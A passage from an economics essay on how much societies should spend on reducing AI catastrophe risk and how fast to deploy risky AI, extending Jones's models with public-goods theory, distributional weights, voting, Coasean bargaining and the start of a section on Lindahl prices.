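Official figures for the value of a statistical life offer a rough way around that problem. Suppose a safety measure would cut catastrophe risk by 0.01 percentage point, or one chance in 10,000. The measure is worth $1,000 to a person whose value of a statistical life is $10 million, and $340 billion to 340 million such people, about the population of the United States. Stanford GSB puts 1 percent of the country's GDP at about $310 billion, so the total is slightly more than 1 percent of GDP.

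If the measure costs $100 billion, it is worth buying under the rule, since each person could pay $294 for something worth $1,000 to them. But nobody would buy it alone. Even a company with 5,000 employees that cared only about its own staff would value the measure at just $5 million. The United States as a whole should buy it at any price below $340 billion, even if it ignores the benefit to the rest of the world.

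### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025) uses the same reasoning to ask how much to spend on reducing the risk if AI development goes ahead. The paper starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar effort might be justified.

In the model, N identical people each spend x out of their income on safety and consume the rest, c. A catastrophe may happen at the end of the period. If it doesn't, each person goes on to enjoy a remaining life of value W, discounted to the present. The risk depends on everyone's total spending, Nx, so it can be written p(Nx). Each person's welfare is

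u(c) + [1 − p(Nx)]W.

If everyone spends one dollar more, each person loses u′(c), and total spending rises by N dollars. The best amount satisfies u′(c) = −Np′(Nx)W, where −p′ is the fall in risk per extra dollar of total spending. Rearranged, this is

N × W/u′(c) = 1/[−p′(Nx)].

W/u′(c) is one person's marginal rate of substitution, so the left side adds up N equal rates. The right side is the cost of one more unit of risk reduction. This is the Samuelson rule for identical people, although Jones presents the model as the choice of a single representative person. Someone deciding alone how much to contribute would leave out the N, and in a country of 340 million would count only a 340-millionth of the benefit.

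Jones assumes that part of the risk can never be removed and that each extra dollar removes less of the rest than the one before. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Half of that risk can be removed, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75 percent. The baseline also sets the value of a statistical life at $10 million and γ at 2. Under these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

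Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
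| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Value of a statistical life of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

When spending becomes more effective, the best amount to spend can fall. If spending a year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk.

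Jones also runs 10 million simulations, drawing values at random from wide ranges. The initial risk, for example, ranges from zero to 2 percent, and the share of it that spending can remove ranges from none to all. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP and is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs. Allowing an initial risk of up to 10 percent raises the average to 20.7 percent.

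In a third of the runs, the best amount to spend on safety is zero, because even the first dollar would be worth more if spent on consumption. This happens when the risk is tiny or when money does little to reduce it. By Jones's calculation, the first dollar in the baseline buys about three dollars' worth of safety, so the best amount falls to zero if the spending is five times less effective or if the initial risk is 0.1 percent.

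### A problem with the baseline

The baseline result fails a quick check against the $340 billion example. Spending 15.8 percent of a $31 trillion GDP each year for ten years comes to about $49 trillion, and it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $340 billion for each hundredth of a point, that reduction is worth about $11 trillion, so people would be paying more than four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

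The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but measures spending in ten-year periods, so the model counts the safety bought by ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. The paper's introduction avoids this by taking the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1 percent risk and spreading it over 10 to 20 years, which gives 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Removing a third of the risk can't be worth 15.8 percent a year if removing all of it is worth at most 10 percent.

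With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. It is also zero in most of the simulated runs. Among the variants in the table, only the one that gives weight to future generations has a best amount above zero, at about 5 percent of GDP.

Large spending is still justified if the risk is higher. The mismatch is a factor of ten, so a tenfold higher risk exactly offsets it, and optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP at an initial risk of 10 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, one of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers, it is 8.3 percent. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. Jones's general conclusion that safety deserves far more money than it gets now is therefore still plausible, but in the baseline a 1 percent risk isn't enough to justify it.

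In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also conclude from ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They don't rely on the welfare of future generations, because an argument that gives it great weight would justify reducing the risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices, and no democratic government could accept that.

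### How much safety does money buy?

The weakest number in the model is the effectiveness of spending. The newspaper DT Next describes the forecasts of AI risk that Jones collected as "estimates, or guesstimates", but there isn't even a survey for effectiveness. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and varies this share between zero and 99 percent in the simulations.

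The best level of spending depends heavily on this guess. At an initial risk of 5 percent, and with the full cost included, it is 8.3 percent of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and zero if it would remove only a fifth. Jones's rough calculation at the start of the paper uses a far more cautious assumption, that a 1 percent increase in spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its current level. In the baseline, the figure is about 0.28 percent.

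Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubts the comparison with Covid-19 for a similar reason in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* During the pandemic, people could see the deaths, and the cost of shutting down the economy was well defined. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would pay for. Lashkari suggests climate change as a closer parallel and puts the current share of US spending on it at 0.6 to 1.2 percent. That is well below most of Jones's figures, but climate spending may also be too low, since a stable climate is a public good too.

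We can also ask how effective a given budget would have to be to be worth it. In a talk in August 2025, Jones said that spending $100 billion a year would be straightforward to justify. Over ten years this is $1 trillion, so at $340 billion per hundredth of a percentage point, it must lower the risk by about 0.03 points. If Jones's guess about effectiveness is right, it would lower a 5 percent risk by nearly 0.06 points, which is enough, and a 1 percent risk by about 0.01 points, which is not. A safety researcher may find it easier to judge whether a trillion dollars could lower the risk by 0.03 points than to estimate how much spending a whole year's GDP would lower it.

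Lashkari also questions the surveys behind the risk estimates, because question framing and overconfident respondents may distort the answers. People may not want to rely on a single estimate. Economists call people ambiguity-averse if they dislike not knowing the odds, and one way to model them is to assume they plan for the highest probability of catastrophe they consider plausible. If the plausible range is 1 to 10 percent, such a person would spend as if the risk were 10 percent. On the other hand, Lashkari notes that people will learn more about the danger as they adopt AI, while in Jones's model they decide everything at once.

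Lashkari's most important doubt is whether spending on safety is separate from the pace of development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI advances. Jones treats the two choices in separate papers, the first on how long to run a risky AI and the second on how much to spend on making it safer. In the Samuelson rule, both choices belong to F(p), the most that people can consume at a given level of risk, and reaching that maximum requires the cheapest mix of slowing down and safety research. If slowing down would cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point for $200 billion and research would do the same for $300 billion, both pass the test because they cost less than $340 billion. But society should slow down more and spend less on research until the last hundredth of a point costs the same either way.

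## The efficient pace when people tolerate different risks

If the amount of safety work is fixed, the only choice left is how long to run a risky AI. Jones's stopping rule gives the answer for a society of identical people, but Jones doesn't work out the efficient pace when people differ in income or risk aversion. The extension below uses the Samuelson rule to cover that case, and neither the extension nor its numbers are Jones's.

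### Extending the stopping rule

Suppose that consumption grows at rate g for everyone while the AI runs, and that everyone faces the same yearly risk δ. Person i consumes cᵢ and values a year of life at vᵢ years of that consumption. If the AI runs for one more year, this person can consume gcᵢ more in every later year. There is also a chance δ that they won't be alive to enjoy those years, each of which is worth vᵢcᵢ to them. Their net gain, per year of later life, is

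cᵢ(g − δvᵢ).

People whose vᵢ is below g/δ gain from another year of AI, and people whose vᵢ is above it lose. At the efficient pace, the gains and losses cancel out:

Σcᵢ(g − δvᵢ) = 0.

Rearranged, this is

Σcᵢvᵢ / Σcᵢ = g/δ.

The left side is the average value of a year of life, weighted by consumption, so people with equal consumption count equally.

### Two groups with the same income

Suppose two groups, A and B, are the same size. Everyone consumes 1 today and values a year of life, v, at six years of consumption. As in Jones's main case, g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, so the average v must reach 10. The groups differ only in their risk aversion, γ. Group A has γ = 1, so its v is 6 + ln c, and group B has γ = 2, so its v is 7c − 1.

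Both groups have v = 6 today, so they would pay the same for a safer car. They differ only in how much more they will value their lives as they get richer. Because of this difference, group A would run the AI for 40 years if it decided alone, and group B for 4.5, as in Jones's table.

For the two together, the rule requires

[(6 + ln c) + (7c − 1)] / 2 = 10, or 7c + ln c = 15.

The solution is c ≈ 2.04. Consumption takes about 7.1 years to reach that level at 10 percent growth, and the total risk by then is 6.9 percent.

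| Pace | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total risk | A's value of a year of life | B's value of a year of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's choice | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4.4% | 6.5 | 10 |
| Samuelson rule | 7.1 | 2.04 | 6.9% | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Midway between the two choices | 22.3 | 9.26 | 20% | 8.2 | 64 |
| A's choice | 40 | 54.6 | 33% | 10 | 381 |

### Why the efficient pace is close to the cautious group's choice

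Although the two groups have equal weight, the efficient pace is less than three years from B's choice and almost 33 years from A's, because B's value of life, v, rises much more steeply with consumption. When consumption doubles, v rises by 7 for B and by only 0.7 for A.

For the average value of life to rise from 6 to 10, the sum of the two values must rise by 8, and nearly all of that increase comes from B's. Even if A's value stayed at 6 forever, B's would reach 14 after 7.6 years, and the AI should stop then. A's tolerance can therefore delay the stop by at most about three years past the time B would choose.

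At the midpoint of 22 years, A would still slightly prefer to continue. Another year would raise consumption by 10 percent, but it would also bring a danger that A counts as a loss of 8.2 percent of consumption and B counts as a loss of 64 percent. The midpoint reflects where each group would like to stop, but not how much each minds going past that point.

A small cautious minority also has a large effect.

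| Share of people in group B | Efficient years of AI use | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 33% |
| 1% | 28.7 | 24.9% |
| 10% | 15.5 | 14.4% |
| 50% | 7.1 | 6.9% |
| 90% | 4.9 | 4.8% |
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4.4% |

If one person in a hundred belongs to group B, the efficient running time falls by more than 11 years. By then people are many times richer than today, and at that level of consumption each member of B would give up an enormous amount to reduce the danger slightly.

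Policy models often assume one typical person instead of a mixed population. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts measured γ at around 1.5, halfway between the two groups' values. A society in which everyone had γ = 1.5 should run the AI for 8.1 years and accept a risk of 7.8 percent. That is a year longer than for the mixed society, although the average γ is the same. In this model, when people start with the same consumption and the same v, differences in γ always shorten the efficient run, because raising γ increases the value of life by more than lowering γ by the same amount reduces it. A planner who knows only the average γ will therefore run the AI for too long.

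### Efficiency without agreement

After 7.1 years, neither group is content. One more year would still raise consumption by 10 percent. A considers the extra danger as bad as losing 6.7 percent of consumption, so it would gain 3.3 percent on balance. B considers it as bad as losing 13.3 percent, so it would lose 3.3 percent. Consumption is $40,000 today and would be about $82,000 by then. A would therefore give up roughly $2,700 a year for one more year of AI, and B would give up the same amount for one year less.

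A run of 7.1 years is efficient because these two amounts are equal, so it is the only length at which A and B can't both gain by one paying the other to change it. At 4.5 years, A would gain 3.5 percent from another year and B would lose almost nothing from a slightly longer run, so A could pay B to accept the extra time and both would benefit. Past 7.1 years, B could pay A enough to accept a shorter run.

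If payments are impossible, every pace between 4.5 and 40 years is efficient in a weaker sense, because any change would hurt one of the groups. The Samuelson rule narrows the range to one pace based on what people would be willing to pay. It doesn't require anyone to pay, and without payments B is worse off than at its own preferred pace. For B, 4.5 years of AI is as good as a safe and permanent 9 percent rise in today's consumption, and 7.1 years is as good as a 6.6 percent rise.

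B still prefers the efficient pace to having no AI at all, and would do so for running times up to about ten years. But a cautious minority may prefer no AI. If B is only a tenth of the population, the efficient running time is 15.5 years, which for B is as bad as losing 16 percent of today's consumption.

Bostrom discusses similar conflicts between old and young or rich and poor, and considers giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off, which would favour an earlier launch. The Samuelson rule has no such weights, so it would count a dollar that a sick person would give up for speed the same as a dollar that a healthy person would give up for safety.

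The two groups disagree only if the yearly risk is below the break-even level of about 1.7 percent. Above it, neither would start the AI, since both have v = 6 today.

### Averaging, voting and adding up happiness

If a committee averaged the risks that people prefer, it would choose nearly three times the efficient risk. A prefers 33 percent and B prefers 4.4 percent, so the average is 18.7 percent, which means running the AI for 20.7 years. The result also depends on what the committee averages. Averaging the preferred running times gives a risk of 20 percent, and averaging the preferred levels of consumption gives 28 percent.

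For B, a run of 20.7 years is as bad as losing 29 percent of today's consumption. A gains a great deal from it, but no share of A's gains could make up for B's loss. B's utility cannot exceed 7, so once the total risk is above about 13 percent, nothing can make B as well off as B would be at the efficient pace.

With two groups, majority voting gives the larger one everything it wants. One more member of A would move the outcome from 4.5 years to 40. Bergstrom (1981) explains in *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* that Bowen showed a majority vote is efficient if everyone pays the same share of the cost and the marginal rates of substitution are spread symmetrically around the middle.

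Voting comes much closer to the efficient time when opinions are less divided. Suppose values of γ are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The middle voter has γ = 1.5 and chooses 8.1 years, while the efficient time is 7.7. The result is slightly too bold because the most cautious voters' value of life is further above the middle voter's than the boldest voters' is below it.

A planner could instead add up everyone's expected utility, as Jones does for a population with the same preferences. If an extra dollar today is worth the same to A and B, this planner runs the AI for about ten years, until B has no gain left from it. The planner goes past the efficient pace because B's marginal utility falls faster. When consumption has doubled, an extra dollar is worth half as much to B as to A, so B's objection, measured in utility, counts for half as much. A different scale for the two groups' utilities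 would change the answer, and no one could tell from what they buy which scale is right.

### Letting the most cautious decide

A right of veto would give B the 4.5 years it prefers, with a risk of 4.4 percent. Of the alternatives, this is the closest to the efficient pace, and it protects B from any risk that B would refuse. But A would be worse off, because the efficient 7.1 years is worth as much to A as a safe 29 percent rise in today's consumption, and 4.5 years is worth only an 18 percent rise.

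The two results are close because half the population in the example is cautious and nobody is more cautious than B. If only 1 percent belonged to B, a veto would still stop the AI after 4.5 years, even though the efficient time would be 28.7 years. One person with γ = 3 would cut the veto time to 2.4 years, and one with γ = 10 would cut it to less than seven months. Anyone who already valued a year of life at more than ten years of consumption would stop the AI from starting, and a population of billions certainly includes such people.

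### Letting developers decide

If developers share group A's preferences and can choose the pace, they will run the AI for 40 years and expose everyone to a 33 percent risk. For group B, this is as bad as losing 57 percent of today's consumption.

Nobody has shown that developers are like group A, but Growiec and Prettner raise the possibility. So does Jones in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) asks alongside the 33 percent figure, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?"

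Developers may also have more to gain. Bostrom mentions profit, influence and glory as reasons some people might want to hurry. If a developer with γ = 1 could expect their own consumption to grow by 20 percent a year instead of 10, they would want to run the AI for 70 years, at a total risk of 50 percent.

Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. They must set their criteria in advance, so they can't relax them just before releasing a model. This makes companies more consistent, but it doesn't bring anyone else's risk tolerance into the decision.

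*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than each manufacturer, sets the limit for catastrophic aircraft failures at less than one per billion flight hours. It found that no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable limit, so each company's risk tolerance was implicit in its choice of safety measures.

Competition can also produce a pace that no developer would choose. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the danger. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophic failure or loss of control. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months,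 and the chance would be 4.1 percent.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the competition so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how dangerous the real race is, but it shows how companies with the same interests can move far faster when they act separately than they would if they acted together. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies race if the market is large enough, even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them.

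Racing isn't inevitable, however. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up or pause in response to each other while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both companies' profits, which is the only harm they take into account. When the danger is low, both race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or hold back. When the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium because each company would risk too much of its own profit.

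In that model, the level of danger that restrains the companies depends on their profits and is unaffected by B's losses. Gan's common rule also leaves out all losses outside the companies, as well as the gains to customers. Even developers who agreed on a slower pace would have no particular reason to choose the efficient one.

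## Why the efficient risk depends on who is rich

The efficient pace for groups A and B, 7.1 years of AI use, depends on both groups starting with the same consumption. If one group is richer, the Samuelson rule gives a different answer, because what people would give up for safety depends on how much they have. The rule gives a single efficient level of risk only for a given distribution of consumption.

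### A public good with many efficient levels

Bergstrom demonstrates this with two people, C and D, who divide a total wealth of W between private goods and a public good. Each unit of either kind of good costs one unit of wealth. If the amount of the public good is Y and their private consumption is X_C and X_D, their utilities are X_C·Y² and X_D·Y. For one more unit of the public good, C would give up 2X_C/Y and D would give up X_D/Y. Under the Samuelson rule these amounts must add up to the cost, which is 1, so

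2X_C + X_D = Y.

They can't spend more than they have, so X_C + X_D + Y = W. Combining the two equations gives

Y = (X_C + W)/2.

There are two equations and three unknowns, so Y depends on how much C consumes. If W is 100, the efficient amount of the public good is 60 when C and D consume 20 each. It is close to 50 when C has almost no private consumption and close to 67 when D has almost none. Giving C a larger share of private consumption raises the efficient amount because C cares more about the public good.

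### When distribution doesn't matter

With quasilinear utility, Xᵢ + Bᵢ(Y), each person's rate is Bᵢ′(Y) at any level of wealth, so moving money between people leaves the sum unchanged. Bergstrom considers such preferences unrealistic. They imply that rich towns would choose the same public goods as poor ones, and that rich people who paid higher tax rates than their neighbours would always want fewer public goods. The evidence contradicts both predictions.

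Cornes and Bergstrom (1983), in *Independence of Allocative Efficiency from Distribution in the Theory of Public Goods*, identify a wider family of preferences for which distribution drops out:

Uᵢ = A(Y)Xᵢ + Bᵢ(Y).

The function A must be the same for everyone, but Bᵢ can differ from person to person. The marginal rate of substitution is now

[A′(Y)Xᵢ + Bᵢ′(Y)] / A(Y).

Each person's marginal rate of substitution between safety and consumption can rise with their consumption, but the efficient risk is independent of who is rich only if an extra dollar raises that rate by the same amount for everyone. Taking a dollar from one person and giving it to another then leaves the sum of their rates unchanged. Cornes and Bergstrom prove that, under some regularity conditions, only preferences of this form make the efficient amount independent of distribution.

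Even then, everyone must have some private consumption. In another of Bergstrom's examples, two people have three units of wealth between them, and each has utility Xᵢ + √Y. The efficient amount of the public good is 1 if both have some private consumption. If one person owns everything and considers only their own interests, they provide a quarter of a unit. That is also efficient, because the other person has nothing to offer in exchange for more.

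### The value of life rises with income

The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* analyzes 3,870 estimates of the value of a statistical life from 276 studies and finds that the value rises by roughly 1 percent when income rises by 1 percent. Quasilinear utility therefore doesn't fit a risk of death. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* puts the value at $8.5 million for the United States and $2.7 million for the world. The extremes are much further apart, with averages of $107,000 for lower-income countries and $6.4 million for upper-income ones in *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life*.

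The Bergstrom-Cornes form comes closer. If everyone valued their life at the same multiple of their income, the total value would depend only on the world's total income. But people with the same income can differ in how fast their value of life rises with income. With Jones's utility function, an extra dollar of consumption adds 1 + γv dollars to the value of a year of life. At today's average consumption, where v is 6, it adds $7 for the bolder group A and $13 for the cautious group B. Moving a dollar from A to B therefore raises the total by $6 and lowers the efficient risk.

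With a fixed multiple, people would also never become more cautious as they got richer. If v stayed at 6, they would run an AI with a g/δ of 10 forever and never start one with a g/δ of 5.

The value group B places on life may be more sensitive to income than most people's. In Jones's utility function, a 1 percent rise in consumption raises the value of life by γ + 1/v percent, which is 1.17 percent for A and 2.17 percent for B. The OECD's estimates range from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, so distribution may matter less in reality than in the two-group example. But those estimates are based on existing incomes, and nobody has observed how people value their lives after decades of growth at 10 percent a year.

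### Two groups with unequal wealth

Suppose B starts with three quarters of all consumption. Each member of B then consumes 1.5 times the average and each member of A consumes half of it. As before, consumption grows by 10 percent a year and the yearly risk is 1 percent. If k is the factor by which everyone's consumption has grown when the AI stops, the rule requires

¼[6 + ln(0.5k)] + ¾[7(1.5k) − 1] = 10.

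The solution is k ≈ 1.19, which growth reaches in 1.7 years. If A starts with three quarters instead, k is about 4.87 and the AI runs for 15.8 years. Like the equal-consumption example, this calculation extends Jones's model and isn't in his paper.

| Starting consumption | A's choice | B's choice | Efficient time | Efficient risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, B 1.5 | 46.9 years | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 1.7% |
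| A 1, B 1 | 40 years | 4.5 years | 7.1 years | 6.9% |
| A 1.5, B 0.5 | 35.9 years | 11.5 years | 15.8 years | 14.6% |

The technology and each person's γ are the same in all three cases, yet the efficient risk in the last is more than eight times that in the first. This is partly because the rule counts dollars, which gives the richer group more influence, and partly because the risk each person is willing to accept changes with their wealth.

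### Should the rich have more say?

The Samuelson rule gives the rich more say over the risk, which seems wrong because a catastrophe would kill rich and poor alike. On the OECD's figures, an average American would give up $850 for a cut in risk of one in 10,000, and an average person worldwide would give up $270. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, but they would account for about 13 percent of the total humanity would give up. A person in an upper-income country would give up $640 and one in a lower-income country about $11, so the rule would give the richer person's wishes about 60 times as much weight.

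The objection holds even if the rich and the poor have the same attitude to risk. Suppose everyone has γ = 2, but half the population consumes 1.5 times the average and the other half consumes half the average. The poor would like to run the AI for 11.5 years and the rich for less than six months. The efficient time is 2.3 years, much closer to what the rich want. Here the influence of the rich makes the world safer than the poor would choose, but it also reduces growth, which the poor need more than the rich do.

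### Equal values of life

One response is to give every life the same value. US federal agencies already do this, according to Sunstein's *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2023). Supporters say it respects people's equality and gives harm to the poor the same weight as harm to the rich.

Everyone shares catastrophe risk, however, so using the average value for each person doesn't change the total. Cutting the risk by one in 10,000 is worth about $2.2 trillion to 8 billion people, whether officials add up what each person would pay or count the average of $270 for each. Using equal values does change the total when a policy protects some people and not others, such as a safety rule for one town.

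A common value does change what the cut is worth in total if it is above or below the average. If officials used the American figure for everyone, the same cut would be worth $6.8 trillion. But if everyone also had to pay $850 for it, people in the poorest countries, where income is below $1,145 a year, would lose at least about three quarters of a year's income. Sunstein likewise notes that giving more weight to benefits for the poor may not help them if they also pay the costs.

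The OECD recommends different values for different countries by default, but it accepts that a single value may suit policies that affect many countries at once, such as climate policies.

Officials could also value everyone's life as if they had average consumption. In the two-group example, this gives a run of 7.1 years however consumption is actually distributed. But if A has three quarters of all consumption, A wants a run of 35.9 years and B wants 11.5, so a longer run would make both groups better off, including B, the poorer group.

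### Distributional weights

Another response is to give a poor person's dollar more weight than a rich person's. Farrow (2021), in *When All Lives Matter Equally*, shows that a government already does this implicitly when it uses one value of life for everyone, if the amount people would pay to reduce their own risk rises with income. If a person would pay $11 for a cut in risk and the government values that cut at $270, it gives each of that person's dollars a weight of about 25.

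Explicit weights can apply to the costs as well as the benefits. *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis* (Hahn and Muller, 2023) shows how such weights change the amount of a public good a government should provide. In the two-group example, the weights change the chosen risk as follows.

| Weight on a person's dollar | B has three quarters | Equal consumption | A has three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
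| Same for everyone | 1.7% | 6.9% | 14.6% |
| Halves when consumption doubles | 3.7% | 6.9% | 12.5% |
| Falls to a quarter when consumption doubles | 7.4% | 6.9% | 11.4% |

The weights in the middle row count a 1 percent change in anyone's consumption equally, which cancels the advantage of having more dollars. The chosen risk still varies from 3.7 to 12.5 percent, so most of the effect of distribution in this example comes from people wanting different things when they are richer or poorer. The rest comes from the rich having more dollars to count.

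Nobody can infer the right weights from market behaviour, so someone has to choose them on ethical grounds. When B is rich, the right level of risk could be 1.7, 3.7 or 7.4 percent, depending on the weights chosen.

Weights can also lead to waste. With the middle set of weights and a rich group B, the AI would run for 3.8 years. At that point, each member of B would give up about $3,800 a year to shorten the run by a year, while each member of A would give up $1,300 a year to lengthen it by a year. Both groups would gain if B paid A to accept a shorter run. Weights therefore make most sense when such payments are impossible.

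Hemel (2022), in *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance*, warns that attempts to favour the poor through regulation can instead redistribute from poor to rich. Hemel defends the usual American approach of weighting every dollar equally and valuing every life equally, mainly for practical reasons, such as the information that other methods would need.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

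Governments could instead choose the efficient risk and deal with inequality separately. Bergstrom traces this idea to the economist Richard Musgrave, who imagined a government with separate branches for allocation, distribution and economic stabilization. The allocation branch would provide public goods assuming the distribution branch had already divided income properly.

The allocation branch still needs to know what the distribution branch will do. In the example of C and D, it can choose 60 units of the public good if it knows that their private consumption will be equal. But if the distribution branch never redistributes, planning as if it had can hurt everyone, as with the 7.1-year run when A is rich.

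Kaplow (2003), in *Public Goods and the Distribution of Income*, proposes a way to separate the two tasks without first making the distribution fair. The government funds a public good by raising taxes at each income level by exactly what people at that level would pay for it. Everyone is then as well off as before, and the public good has no effect on inequality. If the extra revenue exceeds the cost, the government can return the surplus and make everyone better off.

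Suppose a safety measure is worth $1,800 to a rich person and $300 to a poor one, and costs $1,500 in total. If each pays half, the poor person loses $450. Under Kaplow's scheme, the government collects what the measure is worth to each person, $2,100 in all, then pays for the measure and returns $300 to each of them. Both gain, so the measure can be justified without distributional weights. The tax change also gives people no reason to work more or less, as long as their taste for the public good doesn't depend on how much they work.

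The scheme relies on an income tax, though, which can treat A and B differently if one group is richer, but not if they differ only in their attitude to risk. Kaplow sets such differences in preferences aside. The scheme also requires a government that can tax everyone who benefits, and no government can tax the whole world. It could work for rich and poor Americans, but it can't compensate a poor country for slower growth unless richer countries agree to pay.

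*The value of a statistical life (2013)* also argues that income taxes are a better way to reduce inequality than regulation, though regulation might sometimes be justified as a substitute in a country without a good tax system. The world as a whole has no such system, so the case for some distributional weighting is stronger for a global risk than for a national one.

### Taxes that discourage work

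The correction for taxes that distort people's choices goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1947 that governments should usually spend less than they would under the plain rule. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom 1993) gives a formula for this correction. For example, if a 1 percent increase in the tax rate, together with the spending it pays for, reduces work by 0.2 percent, the last dollar of spending must be worth at least $1.25 to people.

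Economists disagree about the size and even the direction of the correction. Usher (2006), in *Should the Samuelson Rule Be Modified*, compares three positions. Edgar Browning would raise the estimated cost of every project. Atkinson and Stern find that the correction can go either way, because a project may raise or lower tax revenue. Kaplow would make no correction. Usher concludes that each is right under some conditions but favours Browning's approach in practice. Jacobs (2010), in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds is One*, argues that no correction is needed if the government has set its taxes optimally, since the harm from the last dollar of tax then equals the benefit of the redistribution it allows.

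The correction is probably small compared with the effect of distribution. Jacobs mentions a study in which the correction adds 50 cents to each dollar of public spending, while the efficient risk in the two-group example varies more than eightfold depending on who is rich.

### Who has to pay whom

Legal rights are a form of wealth too, since they determine whether developers must pay people to accept risk or people must pay developers to be careful.

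The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that such rights need not affect the outcome. Medema (2021), in *Non-welfarism in the Early Debates over the Coase Theorem*, explains the argument with a chemical plant that pollutes a farmer's water. The plant can filter its waste for $100, while the farmer would have to spend $200 on another water supply. If the farmer has a right to clean water, the plant installs the filter. If the plant has a right to pollute, the farmer pays it between $100 and $200 to install the filter. Either way, the water is clean if bargaining costs nothing.

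This works because the payments are too small to change what clean water is worth to the farmer. Payments over catastrophe risk could be large enough to change what safety is worth to people, who may be willing to pay far less for it than they would demand to give it up. Suppose A and B again start with equal consumption, and whichever group has to pay offers just enough for the other to agree.

| Starting right | What happens | Efficient time | Efficient risk |
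|---|---|---|---|
| B may stop the AI after 4.5 years | A gives B 3% of its consumption for a longer run | 6.7 years | 6.5% |
| A may run the AI for 40 years | B gives A 39% of its consumption for a shorter run | 13.3 years | 12.5% |

Both outcomes satisfy the Samuelson rule, but the risk is nearly twice as high when developers with A's preferences hold the right. Having to pay makes B poorer, so B can afford less safety and also wants less of it. We can't use efficiency to decide who should have the right, because each assignment of rights has its own efficient level of risk. Medema reports that Alan Randall and Warren Samuels made the same point about pollution in the 1970s, against economists who thought the assignment of rights didn't affect the amount of pollution.

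Coase saw harm as reciprocal, since protecting the farmer harms the plant. E. J. Mishan, a welfare economist, replied that the two sides' claims "may not be ethically symmetric". He thought that making victims pay for relief was close to blackmail, and proposed "amenity rights" that would force polluters to compensate them. He argued in part that enjoying clean air does not reduce anyone else's welfare. Medema calls this false, because a factory's owners, workers and customers all lose when it has to cut its pollution. Likewise, a right to safety from AI could delay a cure that a sick person needs.

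The two claims are still unequal, because someone who loses a possible gain from AI can receive compensation, unless they die because of the delay, whereas nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe. This favours a right to safety for most people, but the argument is weakest against those who will die without faster medical progress.

Daniel Bromley went further than Mishan and suggested forbidding people to sell their protection where human health is at stake. In the two-group example, this ban would limit the AI's run to B's 4.5 years, even though A would be willing to pay for a longer run and B to accept the money. A ban may make sense if people sell their safety only because they are poor, or if some of those at risk have no part in the bargain. Coase did not expect private bargaining to work for large-scale pollution, which affects far fewer people than a risk shared by all 8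 billion.

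## Lindahl prices for a shared risk

Shoppers can each see the price of bread and decide how much to buy, so they don't bargain with each other over it. In 1919, Erik Lindahl worked out how prices could also replace bargaining over public goods. Since everyone gets the same quantity of a public good, he let the prices differ from person to person.

### Personal prices

Suppose a society can buy safety in small units that cost m each. Person i has an income of yᵢ and faces a personal price tᵢ for each unit. They choose the consumption xᵢ and amount of safety S that they like best among those they can afford:

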